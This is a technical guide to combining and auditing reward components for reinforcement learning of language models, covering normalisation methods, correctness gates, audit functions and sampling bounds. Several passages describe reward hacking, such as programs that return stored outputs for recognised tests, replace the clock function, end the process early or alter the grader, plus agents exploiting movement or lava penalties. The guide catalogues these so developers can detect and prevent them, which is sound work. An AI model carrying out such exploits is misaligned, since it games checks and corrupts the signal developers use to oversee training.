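Rangapur and colleagues tried normalising each component of OCRia-1's reward separately, but the training run went badly. Several of the components are guardrail penalties, which are zero unless the output has a specific fault. One lowers the reward when the output has more formatting than the page. After normalisation, these penalties had as much influence as the scores they were meant to protect. The model avoided the formatting penalty by removing all formatting, so the formatting score collapsed and the overall score fell with it.

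Guardrails are especially vulnerable because normalisation can make a trivial excess of formatting count as much as a severe one. OCRia-1's training sampled 12 rollouts per page. If one of them incurs a penalty and the other 11 don't, its normalised score is −3.32 and theirs are 0.30, whether the penalty was 0.01 or 1.

Rangapur and colleagues then designed a version that leaves the guardrails unnormalised, sets a minimum for the standard deviation, clips extreme scores, and blends the result with the ordinary advantage. On stored groups of rollouts, this version removed the guardrails' share of the gradient and raised the shares of the chart and table components. They haven't trained a model with it. The minimum for the standard deviation keeps trivial differences from producing large scores. With a minimum of 0.1, for example, the lone penalty of 0.01 would give a score of −0.09, while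 a lone penalty of 1 would still give −3.32.

Verma also tried normalising the search agent's five components separately, but none of four variants did better than a gated sum. Verma concluded that one of them had diluted the correctness signal. Although the method is also called GDPO, it is Verma's own design. The failures are hard to interpret because one variant crashed, another ran out of memory after about 213 steps, and the successful baseline used an additional technique to keep the model's outputs varied.

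The cost penalty, which discourages making many searches, is a more plausible source of conflict between the normalised gradients than Verma's explanation, which is that the components were correlated. Verma notes that rollouts that search well tend to incur a larger cost penalty, so they score well on correctness and badly on cost, and normalisation can give cost enough weight to cancel much of the correctness signal. Correlation alone doesn't make the gradients conflict, because normalising leaves correlations unchanged and two positively correlated components push the model in much the same direction.

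### Choosing weights after normalisation

These failures are partly failures of equal weighting, which GDPO doesn't require. If the normalised components are uncorrelated and all vary, component $k$'s share of the variance is

$$\frac{w_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

With equal weights, the 12 penalties among OCRia-1's 34 components would have a combined share of 35%. If each penalty had a quarter of the weight of a score, their combined share would be 3%. A designer can also choose the shares first and calculate the weights from them. To give correctness an 80% share and four other components 5% each, the designer would make the correctness weight four times each of the others.

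GDPO applies the weights after normalisation, so when only one component varies in a group, the advantages are proportional to that component's weight. A small weight therefore keeps the group's update small relative to those from other groups. GRPO removes this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's total reward, which cancels the weight.

Lower weights don't solve every problem, though. A guardrail with a small weight still penalizes trivial and severe faults equally, so a weight low enough to make trivial faults harmless may be too low to deter severe ones. Halving the weight of the easy length component described earlier also hardly changed how many answers were too long, even with GDPO.

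Some methods set the weights from the scores themselves. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate responses on ten safety rules and compared the ratings with human preferences. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the possible values, the less often they agreed with the human preferences, with a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. The method therefore gives evenly spread ratings less weight, on the theory that they resemble guesses. The paper tested it on reward models for safety, not in training with GRPO. It would transfer badly to a reward with guardrails, because a penalty that is almost always zero has very concentrated scores and would therefore get a large weight.

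### Changing only the denominator

CorrGRPO keeps the weighted total and changes what GRPO divides it by. Hu and colleagues replace the standard deviation with the square root of the summed correlations between components:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}},$$

where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between components $k$ and $l$ within the group. The sum includes each component's correlation of 1 with itself and leaves out components that don't vary. If $m$ components vary and are uncorrelated, the denominator is $\sqrt{m}$. If they are perfectly correlated, it is $m$, so adding an exact copy of the only component that varies leaves the advantages unchanged.

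CorrGRPO changes how much each group counts, but not the ranking or any component's share within a group, because every answer in a group has the same denominator. When four programs run but fail with similarities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, only similarity varies, and the denominator is 1. The advantages are −0.09, −0.03, 0.03 and 0.09, while GRPO's range from −1.34 to 1.34. If the two most similar programs pass, the advantages are −0.20, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.20. Measured by squared advantages, the group with passing programs counts about 7.7 times as much as the group without them. The two groups count equally in GRPO, and the ratio is 29 in Dr. GRPO.

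CorrGRPO therefore reduces the influence of groups in which only a minor component varies. Cutting the similarity weight from 0.30 to 0.03 would also shrink the first group's advantages by a factor of ten, whereas it has no effect in GRPO. But similarity alone still determines the ranking within that group. In both examples, CorrGRPO's advantages are several times smaller than GRPO's, so any penalty in the training loss for moving away from the starting model becomes relatively stronger, and the developer may have to adjust it.

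Hu and colleagues trained four models on the coding reward and measured the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

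CorrGRPO has the highest average score at every model size, but it does not lead on every benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 10.29% of problems after CorrGRPO and 13.14% after GRPO, a difference of five problems. The largest gain was for the 7-billion-parameter model on test problems from the training dataset, where it solved 24.12% after CorrGRPO and 15.79% after GRPO. However, fewer of its programs ran without an error (80.70% compared with 85.53%). One would expect this pattern if CorrGRPO gives more influence to groups in which some programs pass. The table gives one result per setting with no spread across runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

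Other changes to GRPO achieved much of the same improvement. Hu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, the variant that discards groups without variation, and filtered the groups by the passing component. This model averaged 50.68%, less than a percentage point below CorrGRPO. DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways too, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement, but it is a simple way to stop similarity from driving updates when no program passes. Adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO lowered the average slightly, from 48.88% to 48.21%. There, the denominator is the same for the whole batch, so it can't change how much one group counts relative to another.

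The comparison with GDPO also depends on the weights. If a GDPO run on this reward used equal weights, similarity would count as much as passing, and the result would be weak evidence of how GDPO performs with the configured weights.

### Reducing weights during training

OCRia-1's final training used weights set by hand, with an automatic adjustment as a safeguard. Rangapur and colleagues keep a running estimate $S_j$ of how much each panel $j$, one of the reward's 16 groups of components, varies between rollouts for the same page. At each step, $S_j$ becomes nine tenths of its old value plus one tenth of the panel's current standard deviation, averaged over the pages in the step. After 15 steps, the code starts to multiply the panel's weight by

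$$\min\bigl(1, \max(0.3,\; S_j/0.05)\bigr).$$

A panel with an $S_j$ of 0.05 or more keeps its full weight. At 0.02 it keeps 40%, and its weight never drops below 30% of the original. To respect that minimum, the code has to apply the factor to the original weight each time, because multiplying the reduced weight at every step would soon bring it close to zero.

The adjustment reduces the influence of components that vary little, whereas GDPO increases it. This lessens the effect of small, possibly meaningless differences. It can't limit a dominant component, because a component that varies a lot keeps its full weight.

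Low variation may also mean that the model hasn't learned the skill yet, so Rangapur and colleagues allow exemptions for panels on which the model is stuck. Panels for rare page elements can also lose weight. If 5% of pages have a flowchart and the flowchart score has a standard deviation of 0.2 on those pages and zero elsewhere, the average standard deviation is only 0.01, and the panel loses 70% of its weight. This would defeat the method's stated aim of keeping less common elements influential. Averaging only over pages that contain the element would avoid the problem.

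Reorganising the panels can change the weights by accident. OCRia-1's code rescales the panel weights so that they add up to 1, so splitting one target into two panels takes weight from all the others. When the team gave mathematical formulas their own panel, the formula component's effective weight fell to a quarter of its previous value.

### Gates on correctness

In the simplest kind of gate, a component counts only if another component reaches a threshold $t$:

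$$\tilde{R}_k = \begin{cases} R_k & \text{if } C \ge t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is usually correctness. Liu and colleagues applied this to the length component that had filled up before correctness. An answer then earned the point for staying within 4,000 tokens only if it was also correct. This widens the gap between a long correct answer and a short wrong one from 0 to 1. When every answer in a group is wrong, length no longer varies and can't drive the update.

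The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B were:

| | Before training | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AIME answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC accuracy | 82.9% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| MATH accuracy | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Minerva accuracy | 49.8% | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
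| Olympiad accuracy | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 60.8% |

Only the combination of the gate and GDPO scored higher on AIME after training than the starting model. More of its answers exceeded the length limit than without the gate, which is the intended tradeoff if correctness matters more than length. The gate was less helpful with GRPO, where it raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks. AIME has only 30 problems, so even the gain of 4.6 points amounts to about 1.4 problems.

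The gate also made the length weight work as intended. Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the number of overlong answers, whereas the effect had been erratic without the gate.

Combining a gate with GDPO rules out the reversals described above if every extra component is zero for wrong answers and never negative for correct ones. A wrong answer then has the lowest score in its group on every component. Normalising each component preserves that order, so no choice of positive weights can put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one.

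### Why a gate doesn't guarantee a gap

Verma used a smoother gate for the search agent whose reward had risen while its accuracy fell. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference, from 0 to 1. The reward was

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,E, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $E$ is the sum of the extras: credit for grounding minus the penalties for cost, repeated queries and invalid tool calls. The factor $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a perfect one.

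Unlike a strict gate, this lets a partly correct answer earn some of the extras, which helps when few answers are fully correct but also allows overlap. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that isn't an advantage with GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. The table shows the totals if the extras can range from −1 to 1.

| F1 | Gate | Lowest total | Highest total |
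|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.73 |

A half-correct answer with good search behaviour can score 0.81, while a correct answer with bad behaviour can score 0.27, so the gap is at most −0.54 even with the gate. To keep every correct answer ahead of every half-correct one, the designer would have to limit the extras to between −0.48 and 0.48. If answers with an F1 of 0.9 can occur, the range shrinks to about −0.07 to 0.07. A very small gap may be acceptable in that case, since an answer that matches 90% of the reference may differ only in an article or a title.

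Large penalties inside the gate can make wrong answers score higher than correct ones. If the extras fall to −1.5, a correct answer scores −0.10, while a completely wrong one with the same behaviour scores 0. This problem can occur whenever the extras can fall below about −1.37. A developer can detect it by scoring one correct answer with every penalty at its maximum.

Putting penalties inside a gate also exempts wrong answers from them. An agent that repeats the same query 20 times and answers wrongly gets the same reward as one that searches sensibly and answers wrongly. If the agent is wrong most of the time, training does little to discourage the repetition. OCRia-1's length gate avoids this by multiplying only the seven content scores and leaving the penalties outside. An output much longer than the reference loses credit for content and still receives the full penalties for length and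 repetition. The developer then has to check that the ungated penalties can't add up to more than the gap.

### When a gate leaves too little to learn from

A strict gate can remove the only variation in a group. If the coding reward gave credit for similarity only to programs that pass, a failing program could earn at most 0.40, and the gap between passing and failing programs would widen from 0.25 to 0.55. But groups in which every program runs but fails would no longer produce an update unless some programs broke the format rules.

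For the smallest model in *CorrGRPO*, this would rarely matter at first. If all problems were equally hard, all eight programs would run but fail in about 2% of groups at the model's success rates before training, and in about 26% at its rates after GRPO training. The gate therefore removes more updates as the model learns to write programs that run, so the developer should recount the groups without variation on later versions of the model. Whether the lost updates matter depends on whether similarity was leading the model towards correct programs.

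If the components are multiplied, a zero on any one of them makes the whole reward zero. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, this helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the difficult science questions in GPQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B used the correct format in 77.5% of its answers after training with the plain sum but only 38.0% after training with the product, about the same as before training. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the product did better than the sum, raising correct format on GPQA from 17.0% to 27.7%. On tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B, the product raised correct format from 64.4% to 88.2%.

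Multiplication can also cause problems when a score is negative. If correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1, a completely wrong answer scores −3 in the right format but 0 in the wrong one. The model then gets a higher reward for breaking the format when its answer is likely to be wrong. Shifting the correctness score to run from 0 to 6 removes this incentive.

A gate can also depend on length. In the captioning experiments, Ye and colleagues give credit for clear and fluent language only if the caption's length relative to a reference caption is within a set range. The lower limit discourages captions that are accurate because they mention very little, and the upper limit discourages padding. They argue that a penalty proportional to the difference in length would push the model towards the reference length too early and limit exploration. As with a correctness gate, if the starting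 model's captions all fail the condition, the language component is zero for every rollout and the model learns nothing from it. Plotting the starting model's caption lengths against the limits would reveal this before training.

### Repairs and the checks to repeat

The repair depends on the fault, and the developer should repeat the relevant checks on the combined reward. For GDPO, the developer should calculate the gap and the inversion rate from the weighted normalised scores, because the plain totals no longer determine the ranking.

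| Fault | Repair | What the repair can cause | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component returns wrong values | Correct the component | New errors in other cases | Constructed answers |
| One component dominates because its scores vary more | Normalise each component, then apply weights | Noise gains influence, or a wrong answer overtakes a correct one | Shares and inversion rate, using normalised scores |
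| A guardrail penalty dominates after normalisation | Leave it unnormalised, or set a minimum standard deviation | The penalty becomes too weak to prevent the fault | Shares, and constructed answers with mild and severe faults |
| Groups in which only a minor component varies count too much | Use CorrGRPO's denominator, or filter groups by correctness | Smaller advantages, or fewer groups to learn from | Size of the advantages in groups with and without correct answers |
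| Small, meaningless differences affect the ranking | Reduce the weight of components that vary little | Less weight on rare elements or skills not yet learned | Each component's mean and share, on the prompts where it applies |
| Wrong answers earn an easy component | Gate the component on correctness | Groups without variation, or overlap if the gate opens for partly correct answers | Gap, and fraction of groups without variation |
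| A gate excuses wrong answers from penalties | Move the penalties outside the gate | The penalties together close the gap | Gap with every penalty at its maximum |

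## Running the checks before a training run

A small team auditing a reward function needs the reward code, a sample of the starting model's answers and someone to read some of them. The checks that take the least effort come first, because repairing an early fault changes the later results. Correcting a parser, for example, changes the totals, the inversion rate and the shares.

| Step | Input | Output | Stop the launch if |
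|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculate the possible gap | Reward code, weights and component ranges | Lowest correct total and highest incorrect total | A plausible incorrect answer can outscore a correct one |
| 2. Score constructed answers | Answers with known proper scores | Expected and actual scores | Any difference has no explanation |
| 3. Sample the starting model | Training prompts and sampling settings | A table of rollouts with every component's score | Many answers are cut off, or the grader often fails |
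| 4. Label the answers | The rollouts and a second way of judging them | A correctness label for each rollout | The correctness component often disagrees with the labels |
| 5. Run the audit function | The labelled table | Ranges, gap, inversion rate, shares, and groups without variation | A real inversion appears, a score is outside its range, or a minor component dominates |
| 6. Search for high-scoring wrong answers | A larger sample, and answers written to exploit the reward | A list of exploits with their totals | The model could plausibly learn one of them |
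| 7. Save the versions | Reward code, parser, weights and prompts | A record of what the team audited | The training job loads anything different |

Some of these conditions need a numerical limit, such as the percentage of cut-off answers that counts as "many". The team should choose these limits before it sees the results, when it has less reason to excuse a bad result.

After repairing the reward function, the team repeats the checks from the start but doesn't need new samples. The starting model hasn't changed, so the team can rescore the stored answers with the new code and keep the answers' existing labels.

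The task itself can also be a reason not to start training. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* advises against training when the model's scores are all at the minimum or all at the maximum, when qualified experts working independently disagree about the answer, or when a model can get the answer right by guessing. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns the same reward as sound reasoning, so the guide suggests asking for an open-ended answer instead.

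### Labelling answers independently

The inversion rate compares total rewards with correctness labels, and those labels must not come from the reward code. If the tests for the vowel-removing problem contain no string with a "u", the program that leaves every "u" in place passes, and its total rises from 0.70 to 1.30. A correct loop with a similarity of 0.5 scores only 1.15. The audit misses this inversion if the labels come from the reward's test-passing component, because both programs then count as correct. Labels from a second set of tests that includes a "u" would mark the first program as wrong and reveal the inversion.

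A second checker can repeat the first one's mistakes if both use the same parser, reference answers or judge model. For code, someone who hasn't seen the original tests can write new ones. For mathematics, a stronger model can read the whole response, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the comparison of answer extractors. A person should then label a few dozen of the same answers to measure how often the stronger model is wrong.

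Label errors can look like faults in the reward. If the labeller wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, a sample with 1,000 correct answers contains 20 high-scoring answers that are mistakenly labelled wrong, and these may outnumber the real exploits. The team should read the inverted pairs before changing anything. Wrongly accepted answers hide faults, so the team should also read some of the top-scoring answers that the labeller accepted.

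For tasks without a single correct answer, the independent label can be a ranking. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends checking that the judge model's scores put several answers in the same order that human experts agreed on.

### The audit function

Each row of the table is one rollout, with its prompt, total reward, component scores and independent label. If a component has a gate, its score is the value after the gate.

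```
audit(rows, weights):
    stop if any total differs from the sum of weights[k] * score[k]

    for each component k:
        range[k] = lowest and highest score[k] in rows

    gap = infinity;  pairs = inverted = tied = flat = 0

    for each prompt's group of rollouts:
        good = totals of the rollouts labelled correct
        bad  = totals of the other rollouts

        if good and bad both contain at least one total:
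            gap = min(gap, min(good) - max(bad))
            for each g in good and each b in bad:
                pairs = pairs + 1
                if b > g: inverted = inverted + 1
                if b = g: tied = tied + 1

        V = variance of the group's totals
        if V < 1e-9:
            flat = flat + 1
        else:
            kind = "none", "some" or "all" of the group correct
            for each component k:
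                add covariance(weights[k] * score[k], total) / V
                    to the list shares[kind][k]

    return range, gap, inverted / pairs, tied / pairs,
           flat / number of groups, average of each list in shares
```

The first line catches components that affect the total but are missing from the table. The function returns the smallest gap observed for any prompt in the sample, which can be much larger than the possible gap from step 1. If no prompt has both correct and other answers, the gap and the inversion rate are undefined, and the code should report them as undefined rather than as zero.

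The audit function also needs testing, and an earlier example can serve as the test. In that example, all four programs run, their similarities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the two least similar programs pass. The function should return a gap of 0.42, an inversion rate of zero, and shares of 123% for passing and −23% for similarity.

### How many answers to sample

The team should sample whole groups with the same group size, temperature, length limit and prompt template as in training. At a lower temperature, the answers to a prompt are more alike, so the sample contains fewer unusual answers and too many groups without variation.

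A simple random sample of prompts may consist mostly of problems that the model always or never solves, which provide no pairs for the inversion rate. To avoid this, the team can sample a few answers to each prompt, sort the prompts into bands by success rate, and draw the same number of prompts from each band. It should then sample new groups of answers for the audit, because chance variation in the first answers partly determined which prompts were selected.

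Averages over the whole dataset must then weight each band by its share of the training data. Suppose that similarity has a share of 70% on the hardest prompts and 10% on the rest. If the hardest prompts make up a quarter of the sample but 60% of the training data, the plain average over the sample is 25%, while the correct average for the training data is 46%. Components that apply to few prompts need a band of their own. If flowcharts appear on 5% of document pages, a random sample of 200 pages would contain only about ten with a flowchart.

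A sample without inversions puts an upper limit on how common they are. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of answers, the chance that $n$ independent answers contain no example is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$. With 3,000 clean samples, the bound is 0.1%.

A run of 500 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, produces about 4.1 million responses. A fault that affects one response in a thousand would appear about 4,000 times, or about eight times per step, even if training didn't make it more common. Training probably would make it more common, because a response that scores higher than 15 others with equal scores gets an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16.

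The 3,000 samples are just over a third of one training step, so the team can check more. If 30,000 samples show no fault, the bound falls to about 400 occurrences in the run. The team would need over 12 million fault-free samples, three times as many as in the run itself, to show that fewer than one occurrence is expected. Microsoft (2026) recommends a baseline evaluation on 10 to 100 examples before training. That gives a rough idea of how well the model performs, but 100 fault-free samples are still consistent with a fault that appears 120,000 times in the run.

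Answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so it is safer to count groups than individual rollouts. In groups of 16, 3,000 rollouts come from about 188 prompts, and if no group contains an inversion, the upper bound is 1.6% of groups. An inversion can occur only in groups with both correct and other answers, and the bound for those groups is looser because there are fewer of them.

### Searching for high-scoring wrong answers

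Random sampling can't rule out rare faults, so the team should also look for them directly. One way is to score tens of thousands of answers, sort them by total reward and read only the ones at the top.

Correct answers can far outnumber exploits at the top of the list. If 20% of 30,000 answers are correct and 0.1% exploit the reward, there are 6,000 correct answers and 30 exploits. A quick second check, such as another set of tests, can remove most of the correct answers before anyone reads the list. Prompts that the model never solves don't need this filter, since even the highest-scoring answer is wrong. Reading the top answer to each of these prompts also shows what GRPO will reinforce when a group has no correct answer.

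The team should also sort by individual components. If the grader times a program in the same Python process that runs it, the program could replace the clock function and appear to take no time. It might still pass every test, so a search limited to wrong answers would miss it, but sorting by speed would put it near the top.

The second way is to ask a language model to write answers that score well without doing the task. The model gets the prompt, the reward code and a few scored examples. The team scores the model's answers with the real reward function, returns the scores and asks for better attempts. For the coding reward, the model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored outputs, or one that ends the process before the tests finish. These programs should run in an isolated environment, because some may be written to alter the grader.

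An exploit matters most if the starting model could reach it in small steps, or if it scores above the average of the starting model's answers. A complicated attack that needs access to the reward code is less urgent for a small model that has never been shown the code, but it still reveals a weakness that a more capable model might find.

How much effort to spend depends on how closely the check matches the goal. Verma rates the mismatch as low for exact answers in mathematics, low to medium for tests of code, and high for rewards based on search behaviour or steps completed in a web form. A program can carry out all of these checks, so automatic verification doesn't make a score hard to exploit.

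### What to record

The record should let someone recalculate every result later, including after the reward code has changed. Verma recommends saving one line per rollout, with fields that include the following:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Run, step and sample identifiers, and a hash of the prompt | Matching an answer to a model version and finding repeated prompts |
| Full text of the answer, including tool calls | Scoring the answer again with new code |
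| Total reward and every component's score | Finding the component that an answer exploited |
| Correctness, separate from the total | Finding answers whose reward and quality disagree |
| Format errors, parsing errors and truncation | Separating failures of the grader or length limit from bad answers |
| Versions of the reward code and the parser | Explaining why the same answer has two different scores |

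The independent label needs its own field if the correctness field comes from the reward code. Without version fields, a change to the code can look like learning. For example, if someone loosens a parser halfway through a run, the average reward may jump even though the model's answers haven't improved.

Saving everything takes a lot of space, so Verma suggests full logs for evaluations and, if necessary, a sample of the rollouts during training. The sample should consist of whole groups, because a team can't calculate shares or inversions from isolated rollouts. Component scores take up much less space than the text, so the team could save the scores for every rollout and the text for only some groups.

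Training software doesn't always give the reward function everything the log should record. In veRL, an open training library, the function often receives only the answer's text and the reference, according to Verma. Any tool calls must then be extracted from the text, which adds another parser that can fail.

### What training tools log and test

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, uses ordinary Python functions as rewards, so a developer can run them on test answers without starting a training job. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL logs the mean and standard deviation of each function's rewards, the fraction of groups whose rewards don't vary, and the fraction of truncated answers. A reward function can also add columns to the table of completions, such as the extracted answer or an error status.

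These summary statistics aren't enough to calculate shares, which also depend on the covariances within groups. Their definitions vary too. The documentation for TRL's development version defines the total reward's standard deviation over the full batch, whereas the TRL documentation cited earlier describes an average within groups. Swift, another training library, logs a within-group average for the total but calculates the figures for individual functions over all completions. The logged figure for a component therefore doesn't show how much that component varies within groups.

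OpenAI's fine-tuning service has one endpoint that validates a grader's configuration and another that runs the grader on a sample answer. A test run returns the total score, the component scores and 11 error flags, according to *Alpha*, OpenAI's reference page for these endpoints. Separate flags cover an answer that the grader couldn't parse, a crash in the grader's code and a server failure. The flags help distinguish a crash from a bad answer, because a Python grader that raises an exception gives a score of 0, the same as a bad answer.

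Microsoft advises developers to write grader code that always returns a number, because too many exceptions will make a training job fail. This keeps the job running but can hide the error, so the code should also log a status. Microsoft's 2026 guide also warns that mismatched field names may make the job fail silently or give incorrect scores, for example if the grader looks for a field called "capital" but the data calls it "reference_answer". Running the grader on each reference answer before training would catch this.

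Predibase, another fine-tuning service, shows the individual and total scores for every completion and lets developers compare two completions side by side. Developers can also change a reward function during a run, and the change takes effect at the next step, so the version field is essential. AWS's *Running evaluations and interpreting results* recommends tracking reward-function versions alongside model versions and testing the reward code separately. AWS's *RFT evaluation* explains that the company's service can also run a custom reward function on a model before training to establish a baseline.

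Teams should keep their reward tests in their own code, because fine-tuning services can close. OpenAI's fine-tuning platform no longer accepts new users, and existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Fireworks AI has stopped accepting new jobs for its managed reinforcement fine-tuning and now directs developers to a lower-level training interface.

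### Automated reward review

Language models can write and review reward functions, but the best-known systems were built for robots and games and do most of their checking after training. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), a language model writes several candidate reward functions for a simulated robot. Eureka trains an agent with each one, selects the best, and gives the language model statistics on each component so it can write an improved version.

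In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write reward code for tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as finding diamonds underground, and to review the code before training. In the review, GPT-4 acted as a "Reward Critic" and checked whether the code contained syntax errors, departed from the reasoning GPT-4 had given when writing it, or ignored facts about the game. If the code failed, GPT-4 revised it, for up to three rounds. After training, GPT-4 also examined the agent's failed attempts and suggested changes.

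The review before training didn't prevent two exploits in the diamond task. One version rewarded movement, and the agent learned to walk back and forth. A later version penalised lava in the agent's view, and the agent learned to look up or down to avoid seeing it. GPT-4 found both problems only by analysing the trained agent's behaviour.

Li and colleagues also fixed the size of the rewards. At each step, the agent gets 1, 0 or −1 for the final goal or a disaster such as death, plus 0.1, 0 or −0.1 for intermediate progress. In a single step, reaching the goal earns at least 0.9, while progress alone earns at most 0.1. But progress rewards add up to as much as 200 points over 2,000 steps, the time limit for finding a tree, ignoring any discount on later rewards. The same limits would be safer for a language model that gets one total per answer, because the progress reward could count only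 once.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends Eureka's approach by having GPT-5 watch videos of the trained robots. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks, judges how well the robot performed each one, and revises the reward code. This can reveal faults that don't show up in success rates. In one task, a humanoid robot was supposed to push a package gently to a target, but with Eureka's reward it threw the package there, which still counted as success. On four humanoid tasks, the new system's success rate was similar to Eureka's, and GPT-4.1 rated it as following instructions more closely. The evidence on following instructions would be stronger if people had judged the videos too.

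This method is too expensive for most language-model training. It uses five rounds with four or eight candidate rewards each, so each task takes 20 or 40 training runs. Xiaomi reported a cost of $0.9 million for reinforcement learning on its smaller model, and at that price 20 runs would cost $18 million.

Having a language model review the code before training takes only a few calls. The reviewer may miss faults or report some that don't exist, so it should supply an answer that demonstrates each fault it reports. For example, if it reports that similarity can raise a wrong program's score above a correct one's, it could supply the vowel-removing program that leaves every "u" in place, and the team could check the score.

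## What the checks cannot detect

A reward function can pass every check before training and still teach the wrong behaviour, because the checks cover only answers sampled from the starting model and answers the auditors thought to construct. Training then moves the model towards high-scoring answers, including some that neither set contained.

A gap calculated from the weights and ranges holds for any answer the model could write, as long as the correctness component is right. But the inversion rate, the shares and the fraction of groups without variation describe the starting model's answers, so they can change as training changes the model.

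### Ordering answers and ordering models

Even a guaranteed reward gap between better and worse answers only ensures that individual answers are ranked correctly. Training changes a model's policy, which is the probability it gives to each possible answer, and a reward function can rank policies wrongly even if it ranks every answer correctly.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the first function but lower on the second. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three equally valuable rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though cleaning two rooms is twice as valuable. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom avoids this problem if the robot either always or never cleans each room.

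If the robot can also choose at random, that reward fails too. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0, although its true value is twice as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is allowed, any two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

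Under the coding reward, a model that never passes the tests can have a higher average reward than one that usually passes, even though the gap is positive. Suppose one model passes 70% of the time, always with the lowest-scoring kind of correct program (0.95), and otherwise writes programs that earn nothing. Its average reward is 0.665. A model that always writes the "aeio" program never passes but averages 0.70. For a single prompt, the average reward is certain to rank policies by their pass rate only if all correct answers have the same total and all wrong answers have the same lower total. Any component that gives wrong answers different totals, as partial credit must, breaks this condition.

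A reward with partial credit will not necessarily fail. It counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, whether or not training would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call the definition conservative for this reason. They also show that for any finite set of policies, some pairs of different, non-constant rewards are unhackable.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a definition of reward hacking that is easier to test. Reward hacking occurs when a reward correlates with the true objective on the starting model's answers, but optimising that reward leaves the model worse on the true objective than it was at the start. A correlation measured before training can't rule this out, because optimisation can break the correlation.

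### One audit, four outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines what an audit can prove about a repair to a reward model. Suppose the model favours long answers, and a developer subtracts a term that cancels this preference. The repair may succeed. It may instead push the model towards another unwanted feature, such as overconfidence (termed "bias substitution"), or lower the true reward without affecting any other unwanted feature (termed "overcorrection").

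In their setting, the developer calculates scores on a fixed audit distribution of prompts and answers. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, the fully trained model gives it a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The theorem shows that different starting models can lead to different outcomes even when the audit, reward, repair and true objective are the same. No score calculated on the audit distribution can distinguish between these outcomes, even if it uses the true reward of every audited answer.

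The proof uses an example in which each answer has three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the faulty reward is the sum of all three, and the repair subtracts length. In the audit, the features are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the starting models' answers, the features have the same means and variances, but length may be correlated with confidence and quality.

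In this example, training raises each feature's mean by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. If $\rho_Q$ is the correlation between length and quality, quality rises by $(1 + \rho_Q)/\beta$ with the faulty reward and by $1/\beta$ with the repaired one. The repair therefore changes quality by $-\rho_Q/\beta$. By the same argument, it changes confidence by $-\rho_C/\beta$, where $\rho_C$ is the correlation between length and confidence. For $\beta = 1$, the four cases are:

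| Length and confidence, $\rho_C$ | Length and quality, $\rho_Q$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, but another feature shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

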